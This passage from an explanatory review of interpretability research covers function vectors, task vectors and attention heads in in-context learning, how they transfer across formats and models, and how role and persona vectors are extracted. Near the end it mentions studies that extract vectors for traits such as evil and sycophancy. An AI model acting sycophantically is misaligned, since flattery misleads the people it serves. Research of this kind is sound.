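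The effect is larger when some examples are ambiguous. "Put → put" could show either the past tense or copying, whereas "go → went" fits only the past tense. The researchers built prompts with about two ambiguous examples for every clear one and found that the heads attended more to the clear ones. In a past-tense test with ten examples, three of them clear, the clear examples received 61 per cent of the attention in the intact model and 32 per cent in the blocked version, close to the 30 per cent that an even split would give.

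An attention head compares a query vector, computed at the current token, with a key vector at each earlier token, and attends more to tokens whose keys match the query better. It then reads another vector, the value, from each position. When the researchers replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with those of clear examples from other prompts, the preference for clear examples disappeared. The preference therefore depends on the keys, which differ between clear and ambiguous examples even when the examples can't interact.

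Take an invented prompt, "go → went, put → put, sing →", and a vector with two coordinates, one for the past tense and one for copying. The clear example contributes (2, 0) and the ambiguous one (1, 1). Suppose that, with attention between the examples blocked, both keys match the query vector with a score of 1. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so each example gets half of the attention:

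0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5)

Now let "put → put" take in information from "go → went". If its score drops to −0.4, its share of the attention falls to about 0.2:

0.8 × (2, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 1) = (1.8, 0.2)

The copying part shrinks from a quarter of the total to a tenth. The interaction could also change the value, because the model may now treat "put → put" as a past tense. Suppose its contribution changes from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.8). To find out how much each change matters, the researchers took the queries and keys from one version of the model and the values from the other, and measured how well the resulting vector worked. With invented accuracies, the four combinations might look like this:

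| Queries and keys | Values | Function vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Blocked | (1.5, 0.5) | 40% |
| Intact | Blocked | (1.8, 0.2) | 60% |
| Blocked | Intact | (1.6, 0.4) | 46% |
| Intact | Intact | (1.84, 0.16) | 62% |

Using the intact queries and keys adds 20 points with blocked values and 16 with intact values, an average of 18. Using the intact values adds 6 points with blocked queries and keys and 2 with intact ones, an average of 4. The two averages add up to the full gain of 22 points. This division is called a Shapley decomposition, after a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

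In experiments on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, changes to the queries and keys usually improved the function vector more, and more consistently, than changes to the values, which sometimes helped and sometimes made it worse. So the examples improve the function vector mainly by redirecting attention towards the most informative ones.

Entang Wang and colleagues also tested whether the examples or the new word determine which examples the heads favour. They replaced the query vector at the last token with one computed after changing either the examples or the new word. In most ambiguous tasks, changing the examples shifted attention towards ambiguous examples, while changing the new word mainly reduced the total attention to examples. Changing the examples might have had a larger effect because it alters many more tokens. In the capitalisation tasks, however, the new word mattered more. The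 heads seem to favour examples that identify the task, whereas theoretical models of in-context learning often assume that attention goes to the examples whose inputs most resemble the new one.

### Other ways to find the heads

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every head and prompt. Attribution patching estimates the same effects much more cheaply. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes as each coordinate of a head's output changes:

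effect ≈ gradient · (average output − current output)

If the gradient is (0.02, −0.01) and the replacement would change the head's output by (3, 1), the estimated effect is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. Estimating effects this way takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so it is practical to score heads throughout the model, according to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026). *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses this method to rank function-vector heads from 200 prompts.

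The estimate assumes that the probability changes along a straight line, so it can be wrong when the replacement is far from the current output. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the model's output, using rules for each kind of layer to divide the output among the components that produced it. Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, used relevance propagation to select heads for function vectors that represent instructions. They report that it substantially improved efficiency and accuracy. They also got higher accuracy when they distributed the steering instead of simply aggregating the heads' outputs.

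Adler and colleagues select heads without measuring their effect on the answer. From a large body of text, they compute how strongly each head attends, on average, from one type of token to another. They use these averages to predict the head's output on a given prompt and subtract the prediction from its actual output. A large difference indicates that the head is doing something specific to the prompt. They keep the heads with the largest differences on a task and use those differences as the function vector. The resulting vectors worked about as well as those from heads chosen by causal patching, and the method needed only one forward pass. The subtraction should also remove some of the output a head produces regardless of the task, which the original function vector keeps.

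Some heads that respond to the task push the model away from the right answer. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the digits add up to more than 7. After four labelled pairs, the model had to label a fifth. Wang selected heads whose contribution depended on the labels and then changed the rule in the examples to see how each head affected the answer. Across two types of rule and three models, a head supported the right label in 54 results and suppressed it in 27.

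Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, with the largest gain in the 410-million-parameter model, from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent. In the same setting, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the right label by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups together had almost no effect on average, so a researcher who ran only that test could wrongly conclude that none of the heads mattered.

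The heads' roles also depend on the task. One group of heads suppressed right answers on a rule task but supported them when Han-yu Wang tested it on antonyms. However, the selection method differs from the one Todd and colleagues used, so the suppressing heads may not be among those a function vector normally includes.

### Task vectors in small transformers

Large models learn from such varied text that it is hard to tell why a task vector forms. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a much simpler problem. Each training sequence came from one of K Markov chains, processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. The chains had the same ten possible states, but each had its own table of transition probabilities. The model had to predict the next state without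 being told which chain had produced the sequence.

One solution is to count which states have followed each state. If state 4 has appeared six times in the sequence and state 7 followed it five times, state 7 is a good guess after the next 4. An induction head can do this, even for chains that were not in the training data. The other solution is to recognise which training chain produced the sequence and recall its table. This can work with a shorter sequence, but the model must have stored every table in its weights.

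The transformers that used recognition formed a task vector. The first layer encoded each pair of neighbouring states, and the second layer's attention averaged these codes across the sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

Here λ turns a pair of states into a vector, and φ is the task vector. The last MLP combined φ with the current state to predict the next state. When the researchers took φ from a sequence produced by chain B and put it into a run on a sequence from chain A, the model predicted according to chain B.

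This average resembles the sum of example contributions in Gemma, if each pair of states is treated as an example. But the small model's attention spread widely across the sequence and did not concentrate on the most informative pairs.

The solution the model learned depended on the number of chains. Below about 94 chains, it learned to recognise them and never formed an induction head. Above that number, it first learned to count, then switched to recognition with enough training. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 chains it would never switch, and suggest this limit depends on how many tables the model can store.

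They attribute the lower threshold to the relative speeds at which the network learns the two mechanisms. Slowing the learning of the counting mechanism roughly doubled the threshold. When they sped up memorisation by giving a later part of the network the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

When the number of chains is in the middle range, the order is the same as in Pythia, where induction heads appear long before function-vector heads. But with fewer chains, task vectors form without any induction head, so induction isn't a necessary first step in the small model. It may still be necessary in larger models, which learn from far more varied data.

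### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Dong and colleagues, in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like one example, made by blending the original ones. They start from transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention, which learn to infer a matrix W from examples of inputs x and outputs y = Wx. A well-trained attention layer can estimate W, up to a constant factor, by adding one term for each example:

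W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

Each term in W′ multiplies an example's output by the similarity between that example's input and the new input. If a task vector supplies only one blended example, W′ has only one term and therefore has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the same vector.

Suppose the blended example has x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). Then W′ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), but it turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), so it can't convert y back into x. More generally, if a rank-one matrix turns x into y and y into x, both must be multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice gives x = c²x, so c is 1 or −1, which means the matrix can only copy x or reverse its sign.

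Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on tasks that run in both directions at once, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the answer is "d". They used a Llama model with seven billion parameters and ten examples. Task vectors worked well when every example went in the same direction but not when the directions were mixed:

| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse direction | Vector, both directions | Examples, both directions |
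|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English to French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Present to past tense | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Switching between upper and lower case is the clearest failure, because the model gets every answer right when the prompt contains examples. With the vector, it usually produces the right letter but doesn't reliably produce the right case. The results for French and the past tense are weaker evidence, since the model also does poorly on these tasks with examples in the prompt. Copying and antonyms are the exceptions, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the matrix's ability to leave x unchanged or reverse its sign.

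Taken literally, though, the theory also rules out a task that works. If every output were a multiple of the same vector, a task vector couldn't turn 26 different lower-case letters into 26 different capitals either, but it does so 91 per cent of the time. In a real model, later layers can contribute knowledge that the simplified model doesn't have. The mixed tasks may fail for a simpler reason. If the examples' contributions add up, as they do in Gemma, then half the examples contribute "make it upper case" and half "make it lower case", and the sum contains both but no information about when each applies.

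If one vector amounts to one example, adding more vectors should help. It does help a little, but it doesn't remove the limit. In a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, Dong and colleagues inserted a separate task vector at every arrow of a prompt that already contained examples. On two-way tasks with four examples, accuracy was 67.2 per cent with no vectors, 70.4 per cent with one and 72.5 per cent with several. With a single example, using several vectors instead of one added only 1.3 points, less than the variation between repeated trials.

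The linear model also suggests why task vectors form. Transformers trained with and without arrow tokens did equally well, so the vectors at the arrows did not directly improve prediction. They became useful when the training procedure randomly deleted tokens, because the blended example preserved information the model might otherwise have lost. Dong and colleagues argue that other disturbances in language model training could have a similar effect. Their theory also predicts that later examples get more weight in the blend, which matches their measurements in real models and the preference for later examples seen in Gemma.

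Another experiment tested how much of the residual stream carries task information. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama 3 8B prompts that demonstrated several factual relations. They corrupted the prompts, then restored part of the residual stream to its values from the intact prompts. Restoring 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. Restoring the same number of random dimensions, or of dimensions chosen for other tasks, had little effect.

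These 70 or so dimensions cover a family of relations, so a single relation may still need only one vector within them. When Tang and colleagues replaced the model's state in these dimensions with its state for another relation, the model's answers shifted towards that other relation.

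## Do function vectors carry over to other prompt formats, tasks and models?

GPT-J's function vectors still work, though less reliably, when the prompt uses labels other than "Q:" and "A:" or is an ordinary sentence. But in all of those prompts, the next word is the answer. If an antonym vector represents the task itself, researchers should get much the same vector from multiple-choice examples, or from a written instruction without examples. They should also be able to extract such vectors from most models, and for tasks harder than naming a capital.

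### Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven concepts, including antonyms, translation, and cause and effect, in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each concept appeared in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language (French or Spanish), and multiple-choice questions in English. A multiple-choice question lists four words, and the model has to give the letter of the right one.

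For the same concept, vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to vectors from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for different concepts were very similar when they came from the same type of prompt, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. The multiple-choice vectors still formed a separate group when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of its letter, so the use of letters as answers doesn't explain the separation.

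Two vectors can be nearly at right angles and still have something in common, however. Suppose a function vector has four coordinates, for the open-ended format, the multiple-choice format, antonyms and synonyms:

- antonyms, open-ended: (3, 0, 1, 0)
- synonyms, open-ended: (3, 0, 0, 1)
- antonyms, multiple-choice: (0, 3, 1, 0)

The cosine similarity is 9/10 = 0.9 between the two open-ended vectors but only 1/10 = 0.1 between the two antonym vectors, although both antonym vectors contain the same antonym part. Real function vectors could be like this, since they keep whatever the selected heads write on every prompt in a given format. Opiełka and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, which the cosine similarities alone don't establish. They conclude that the vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" and contain no linear representation of the concept that all formats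 share.

### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to look for heads that do represent a concept in the same way across formats. They recorded each head's output on 1,050 prompts and made a table of the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs. A second table has a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a concept and a 0 for every other pair. A head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables. The score is high if the head's outputs are more alike for two antonym prompts in different formats than for an antonym prompt and a synonym prompt in the same format.

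A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. Function-vector heads are chosen entirely by their effect on the model's answer, which plays no part in choosing concept-vector heads. The two methods pick out mostly different heads at similar depths. In all four models, the two top-five lists had no heads in common, and the top-20 lists shared at most four.

The steering test used prompts that mix two tasks. A prompt gave three pairs of antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, then a new English word. Without any intervention, the models tend to continue with the translation, so a working antonym vector should switch them to the antonym. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. The antonym vectors changed the probabilities as follows, in percentage points:

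| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French function vector promoted what look like the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The multiple-choice vector promoted the bracket that comes before an answer letter. This example is favourable because the researchers had tuned the number of heads and the steering strength on antonym prompts. Across all concepts, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched but often lost it when they didn't. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the format they came from.

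Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. They may therefore contain a general signal for answering in a foreign language. With concept vectors, the prompt seems to determine the language of the answer. In a version of the test with Spanish word pairs, antonym vectors from English prompts steered the model to Spanish antonyms.

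Concept vectors, however, had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already demonstrates, but they lack the ability that makes function vectors notable, which is to start a task without any examples.

### How a head can cause the right answer without representing the task in general

A head can score high on the test for a causal effect and low on the test for a shared representation, or the reverse. Suppose a head outputs (1, 0) on open-ended antonym prompts and (0, 1) on multiple-choice ones. Later layers respond to (1, 0) by producing the opposite word and to (0, 1) by producing the letter beside it. The head has a large causal effect because it raises the probability of the right answer in both formats, but its two outputs are at right angles. Suppose another head outputs (1, 1) on antonym prompts in every format. Its similarity score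 is perfect, but if no later component uses its output to choose the next token, its causal effect is zero.

Opiełka and colleagues also took a head's average output from intact prompts in one format and patched it into shuffled prompts in another. In Llama 3.1 70B, patching the strongest head's output from multiple-choice prompts into English open-ended prompts raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23, while patching in the opposite direction raised it by only 0.02. The heads with the largest effects included several function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads.

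So the output of a function-vector head on multiple-choice prompts contains something that helps with open-ended ones, as it would if the vectors for the two formats shared a small antonym part. The shuffled prompt already shows which format to use, which may be why patching in this output helps, while adding the whole multiple-choice vector mostly produces a bracket. In the steering test, the researchers also multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, which strengthened the format part along with the rest.

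The purpose of the concept heads is unknown. Opiełka and colleagues suggest two possibilities but tested neither: the heads may detect the concept and pass it to the function-vector heads, or they may be a backup that is rarely needed.

### Vectors from written instructions

A role prompt such as "You are a lawyer" is an instruction without examples, so it matters for role vectors whether instructions and examples work through the same attention heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the function-vector method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". For each of 50 tasks, they had a large Llama model write many instructions and kept the five that worked best.

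Finding the heads requires a corrupted prompt, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. The researchers instead replaced the instruction with one of three kinds of text of about the same length and probability: random text sampled from the model, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. They then scored the heads by patching, as in the original method. The three replacements led to similar sets of heads, so they averaged the results and kept the top 20 heads, as they did for examples.

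In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts with neither examples nor instructions from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent. But they come mostly from different heads than vectors built from examples. Instructions and examples shared 7 of their top 20 heads in two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and only 4 in two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Even 4 is far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would share fewer than one on average.

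Instructions also seem to depend less on a few strong heads, because their top heads had much smaller causal effects than the top heads for examples. Davidson and colleagues then built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt and averaging those heads' outputs over the other kind. These always did worse than the ordinary vectors. In most tests, choosing heads with instructions and averaging their outputs over examples worked better than the reverse. The researchers conclude that the model follows instructions partly through heads that play a minor role in learning from examples.

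Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy above what either achieved alone, which suggests that they contain different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from making a larger change to the activations.

Post-training matters more for function vectors taken from instructions than for those taken from examples. A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Instruction vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base models. In the OLMo 2 family, which has public checkpoints from each stage, they improved after training on example responses and again after training on preferences, but changed little after the final stage, reinforcement learning. Instruction vectors from several post-trained models also worked in the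 corresponding base models, so those base models can respond to such a vector even though they form a weaker one themselves.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that another method might still find a common representation. They name role prompts as another case where a task representation could be hard to identify. Their results make it unsafe to assume that the heads found with lists of antonyms are the ones that respond to "You are a lawyer".

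### How reliable the vectors are across models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors far more widely than the original 2023 studies, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions.

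They compared each model's accuracy with a vector and no examples to its accuracy with five examples. For function vectors, they ran one version with settings close to the original and another that searched over eight head counts and eight steering strengths. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that exceeded each level, using the best layer for each combination.

| Accuracy relative to five examples | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector |
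|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| Above 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| Above 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| Above 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in 53 per cent of combinations of model and task. The search reduced this to 24 per cent, and for task vectors it was 31 per cent. A model may fail on one task and succeed on others, and a combination can fall short of half despite a large gain over having no examples. The figures from the search are optimistic, because they take the best of 64 settings at every layer on a test of only 50 words.

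These results conflict with the original ones less than they seem to. The accuracies that Todd and colleagues reported are also relative to performance with examples, so they are roughly comparable. By the newer standard, GPT-J's vectors for French (44.7 per cent) and antonyms (48.2) would fall below 50 per cent, and even the one for capitals (83.2) would not reach 90. The same vectors could therefore produce both an average of 57.5 per cent over six tasks, which sounds like success, and a count of combinations above 90 per cent that sounds like failure.

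The newer study also uses more translation tasks (eight of 11, compared with one of the original six), and translating out of English was the hardest kind. It covers many model families that the original did not, including Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. It also searched over layers, while the original experiments inserted the vectors at a fixed depth, and this difference should have made the newer results look better.

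Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, tested function vectors and task vectors on the 18 tasks that Hendel and colleagues had used, in five older models: GPT-J, LLaMA 7B and three Pythia models. Average accuracy was 12.5 per cent with no examples, 48.2 with function vectors, 75.8 with task vectors and 90.8 with 15 examples. Task vectors recovered about 83 per cent of the accuracy with examples, which supports the original claim of 80 to 90 per cent, while function vectors recovered just over half.

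Da Silva and colleagues blame the assumption that only a few heads are responsible for a task. In GPT-J, a capitals vector built from two of the 448 heads worked nearly as well as the best one. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the capitals vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. A sum over that many heads may still trigger the task, but it no longer isolates the part of the model that performs it. Translation out of English also needed more heads than other tasks.

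This explanation doesn't apply to task vectors, which replace the whole state and involve no choice of heads. Their weakness was that results depended strongly on the layer, and the best layer varied between models and tasks. Post-training improved function vectors on average but made task vectors worse. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features, and found no pattern that explained the failures. They suggest that differences in training data or training stages might explain them, but could not test this with controlled experiments.

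### Negation

Most of the tasks so far turn one word into another. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* uses sentences from online reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often". In one task, the model has to find the negation word, here "not". In the other, the negation word is marked, and the model has to find its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. The model has to copy out the scope, put it in brackets or identify it by its last word.

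Function vectors and task vectors worked well for finding the negation word, with accuracies of around 90 per cent in GPT-J and 80 per cent in Qwen3-4B. For bracketing the scope of the negation, accuracy ranged from zero to about 50 per cent, and task vectors did better than function vectors. The tests included only sentences that the model had handled correctly with ten examples, so the failures on scope can't mean that the model was unable to do the task. When it had examples, Qwen3-4B bracketed the scope correctly in 69.8 per cent of all sentences.

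This may be because a scope usually has several words, while a function vector mainly has to set up the next token, or because the examples never produce a clear representation of scope. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The success on negation words is also less impressive than it looks. With ten examples, the models got 62.0 and 64.3 per cent of them right, about the same as a simple baseline at 64.7 per cent. The vector may represent little more than copying the word "not".

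### Images

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) applied the method to two models that accept images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. A prompt shows four pictures, each with the names of two objects in it. The relation between the two objects, such as one being above the other, is the same in all four pictures. The model then sees a new picture and the name of one object, and has to name the object in that relation to it. In the corrupted prompts, the four pictures show four different relations. As in text models, a few heads in the middle layers had most of the effect. The researchers added up the outputs of the top ten heads.

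The models are poor at this task even when given examples, so a vector extracted from those examples can't be expected to do much better. The artificial pictures contain five objects besides the one in the question, so guessing among them would be right 20 per cent of the time. Qwen3-VL got 19.5 per cent without examples and 26.8 per cent with four. In a test with objects that had not appeared before, the function vector reached 23.3 per cent, slightly above the 21.3 per cent for four examples.

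Fu and colleagues then trained the vector on 1,000 labelled questions, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the new objects rose to 72.2 per cent, so it can evidently find the right object when given a suitable vector. In OpenFlamingo, the same training raised accuracy only from 11 to 13.6 per cent. A trained vector contains information from the labels, so its success doesn't show that the model forms anything similar from examples in a prompt.

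The researchers also combined the vectors for above, below, left and right to represent diagonal relations. They weighted each vector in proportion to the probability it gave the right answer in one sample picture, with the weights summing to 1. Qwen3-VL answered 45.1 per cent of diagonal questions correctly with the combined vector and 28.7 per cent with four examples.

Ding and colleagues found that one vector wasn't enough for general questions about photographs. They learned two vectors from labelled answers, rather than taking them from the model's activations, and added them to the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The "readout" vector goes to the last token of the prompt and the words that introduce the answer, and the "context" vector goes to most of the rest, including the question and the image. On a standard set of questions, LLaVA-Interleave-7B scored 27.7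 per cent without examples, 68.6 with eight examples and 76.1 with the two vectors.

A single vector spread over all these tokens does worse, partly because an image takes up hundreds of them. In Idefics2, the last token and the answer words accounted for 76 per cent of the gradient of the model's error, but a shared vector would put less than 2 per cent of its change there. The two groups of tokens also needed changes in nearly perpendicular directions. When the researchers added the trained vectors separately, the readout vector made the model give an answer, while the context vector made the right answer more likely to rank first among the candidates but rarely changed what the model wrote.

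Whether a second vector is needed seems to depend on where the vectors are added. On the 18 text tasks, a single trained vector at the input scored between 27.5 and 43.7 points lower than two, depending on how much the changes needed by the two groups of tokens differed. Its score was therefore very roughly 48 to 64 per cent, below the 75.8 per cent that one extracted task vector achieved at a middle layer. By that depth the last token has already taken in information from the rest of the prompt, so a vector added there doesn't also have to suit the other tokens.

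## How is a role vector extracted?

Methods for extracting function vectors differ in how they choose attention heads, but they all start from prompts that make the model carry out the task. Methods for extracting role vectors have less in common. Some researchers assign the model a role and compare its answers with its ordinary ones, while others never assign a role. In every case, the vector depends on a contrast between two sets of activations, so any difference between the sets, intended or not, ends up in the vector.

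### What a contrast cancels

Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first measures how much chemistry is involved, the second how far the model writes in a chemist's manner, and the third how far it is playing any role at all. On a chemistry question, the model's activation is (5, 0, 0) under its default prompt and (5, 2, 1) under a prompt to act as a chemist. Subtracting one from the other gives

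(5, 2, 1) − (5, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 1)

The topic cancels because it is the same on both sides of the subtraction. The resulting vector encodes both the chemist's manner and role-taking in general, which would also appear in a vector for a pirate or a judge.

A researcher could instead leave the model in its default state and compare the chemistry question with a general one, on which the activation is (1, 0, 0):

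(5, 0, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (4, 0, 0)

This vector encodes only the topic. It would perfectly separate chemistry questions from general ones, even though the model never played a chemist.

Removing role-taking in general requires other roles. Say that a poet's activation on the same chemistry question is (5, −2, 1). The mean of the two roles is (5, 0, 1), and subtracting it from the chemist's activation leaves only the chemist's manner:

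(5, 2, 1) − (5, 0, 1) = (0, 2, 0)

The result now depends on which other roles go into the mean. If a pharmacist at (5, 1, 1) replaced the poet, the mean would be (5, 1.5, 1) and the chemist's role vector would be (0, 0.5, 0), because subtracting the mean also removes what the two professions share.

Real activations have no labelled coordinates, and the effects of topic and role may not simply add up. For example, a model playing a chemist might bring up chemistry when a user asks about holidays, moving its activation from (1, 0, 0) to (3, 1, 1). The difference, (2, 1, 1), then contains some of the topic even though the question was the same in both cases.

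### Comparing a role with the default on the same question

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues subtract the default activation question by question, which gives the vector (0, 2, 1) in the example. They use six occupations, including a lawyer who handles mergers and acquisitions, a professor of corporate law, a general professor, a cashier and a competitive athlete. Each system prompt describes the occupation's habits and ways of reasoning, and how these should affect answers to questions inside and outside its field.

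The model answers the same 90 questions in all six roles. Each role's field supplies 15 of them, so each role has 15 in-domain questions and 75 out-of-domain ones. If the model answered only legal questions as the lawyer, it would be unclear whether the resulting vector reflected the role or the topic of law.

A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 3 for how strongly and naturally it expresses the role, and from 0 to 100 for coherence. The researchers take the median of three scores. They keep an answer if its role score is at least 2, its coherence passes a fixed threshold, and it is not mostly repeated phrases or stray characters. Many answers to questions outside the role's domain score only 2, because a lawyer's answer to a question about sport, for example, may show little of the role beyond small habits.

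For each answer they keep, they subtract the model's default activation on that question. They then average the differences, weighting each one by its score, so an answer with a score of 3 counts one and a half times as much as an answer with a score of 2. Suppose the chemist's differences on two chemistry questions are (0, 3, 1) with a score of 3 and (0, 0.5, 1) with a score of 2. The weighted average is

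[3 × (0, 3, 1) + 2 × (0, 0.5, 1)] / 5 = (0, 2, 1)

The researchers calculate this average separately for in-domain and out-of-domain questions, then give the two results equal weight:

v = 0.5 × v(in-domain) + 0.5 × v(out-of-domain)

If the chemist's difference is (0, 2, 1) in domain and (2, 1, 1) out of domain, the final vector is their average, (1, 1.5, 1). Pooling all 90 questions would give about (1.7, 1.2, 1), because five sixths of them are out of domain. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues repeat the extraction 30 times for each role and average the results.

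Even when the questions are the same, the answer in the role and the default answer are different texts, so the difference can include their length, vocabulary and layout. To limit this, the researchers end every prompt, including the default one, with the same request for four to six bullets or short paragraphs.

### Comparing a role with other roles, or a trait with its opposite

A mean over a few roles is a poor estimate of what roles in general share. Lu and colleagues used 275 roles, from gamers and editors to oracles and hives. They drew up the list with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five system prompts for each role. One example prompt they gave the model was "You are a programmer with encyclopedic knowledge of programming languages and technologies."

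The model answers the same 240 questions in every role, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" The questions are meant to draw different answers from different characters. The model answers each question once under each of the role's five prompts, which gives 1,200 answers per role. Across all roles, that makes 330,000 answers for each of the three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

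A judge sorts the answers into three groups by whether the model plays the role fully, plays it somewhat while still identifying as an AI, or doesn't play it. Lu and colleagues discard the last group and average the activations over all response tokens separately for the other two. A role can therefore have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", if there are at least ten answers for each. This produced between 377 and 463 vectors per model, out of a possible 550.

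These vectors are plain averages, so the chemist's vector in the example is still (5, 2, 1). To find the main ways in which roles differ, Lu and colleagues use principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Before running it, they subtract the mean over all the role vectors, which turns the chemist's vector into (0, 2, 0).

They build the Assistant Axis from the same material, by subtracting the mean of the fully played roles from the model's default activation. In the example this gives

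(5, 0, 0) − (5, 0, 1) = (0, 0, −1)

which is role-taking in general with its sign reversed.

Averaging each role's answers before subtracting can leave the topic of the questions in the role vector, because the judge may reject different questions for different roles. Suppose the chemist's only acceptable answer is to the chemistry question, at (5, 2, 1), and the poet's is to the general question, at (1, −2, 1). The mean is (3, 0, 1), so the chemist minus the mean is (2, 2, 0), which still includes the chemistry topic. Subtracting question by question, as Sampedro Mazon and colleagues do, prevents this. The problem is probably smaller with questions about attitudes than with questions from professional fields.

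A character trait has an opposite, so researchers can use a stronger contrast to extract its vector. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) start from the name of a trait and a short description. An automated procedure writes prompts that elicit the trait and prompts that elicit its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of answers. The researchers concentrate on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, but also extract vectors for politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

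Lu and colleagues used this procedure for 240 traits. For the trait "impolite", for example, one prompt tells the model to be harsh, and the other tells it to stay polite and respectful. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, and a pair of answers counts only if the scores differ by at least 50. Each trait needs at least ten such pairs.

Both prompts tell the model how to behave, so the general effect of receiving such an instruction should cancel. If a chemist's manner were a trait, with one prompt encouraging it and another discouraging it, the contrast might be

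(5, 2, 1) − (5, −2, 1) = (0, 4, 0)

Subtracting activations under a suppressing prompt from those under an eliciting prompt removes the effect of role-taking without needing a large set of other roles. But the resulting vector doesn't show how strongly the model expresses the trait by default. If sycophancy measures 5 under the eliciting prompt and 0 under the suppressing one, the difference is 5 whether the model's ordinary answers measure 1 or 4. Most of the vector comes from adding sycophancy if they measure 1, and from removing it if they measure 4.

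This contrast is also hard to apply to occupations, because they have no clear opposite. An instruction not to be a chemist doesn't specify what the model should be instead, so a poet and a cashier would both satisfy it.

### Comparing questions instead of roles

Potertì and colleagues extract vectors for 29 roles, including chemist, dentist, bailiff and sheriff, without asking the model to play any of them. They start from PersonaHub, a large collection of short descriptions of people, and select those that contain the role's name. One description for the chemist role is "A pharmaceutical chemist who analyses the chemical properties of medical devices". The number of matching descriptions per role ranges from one to 6,948.

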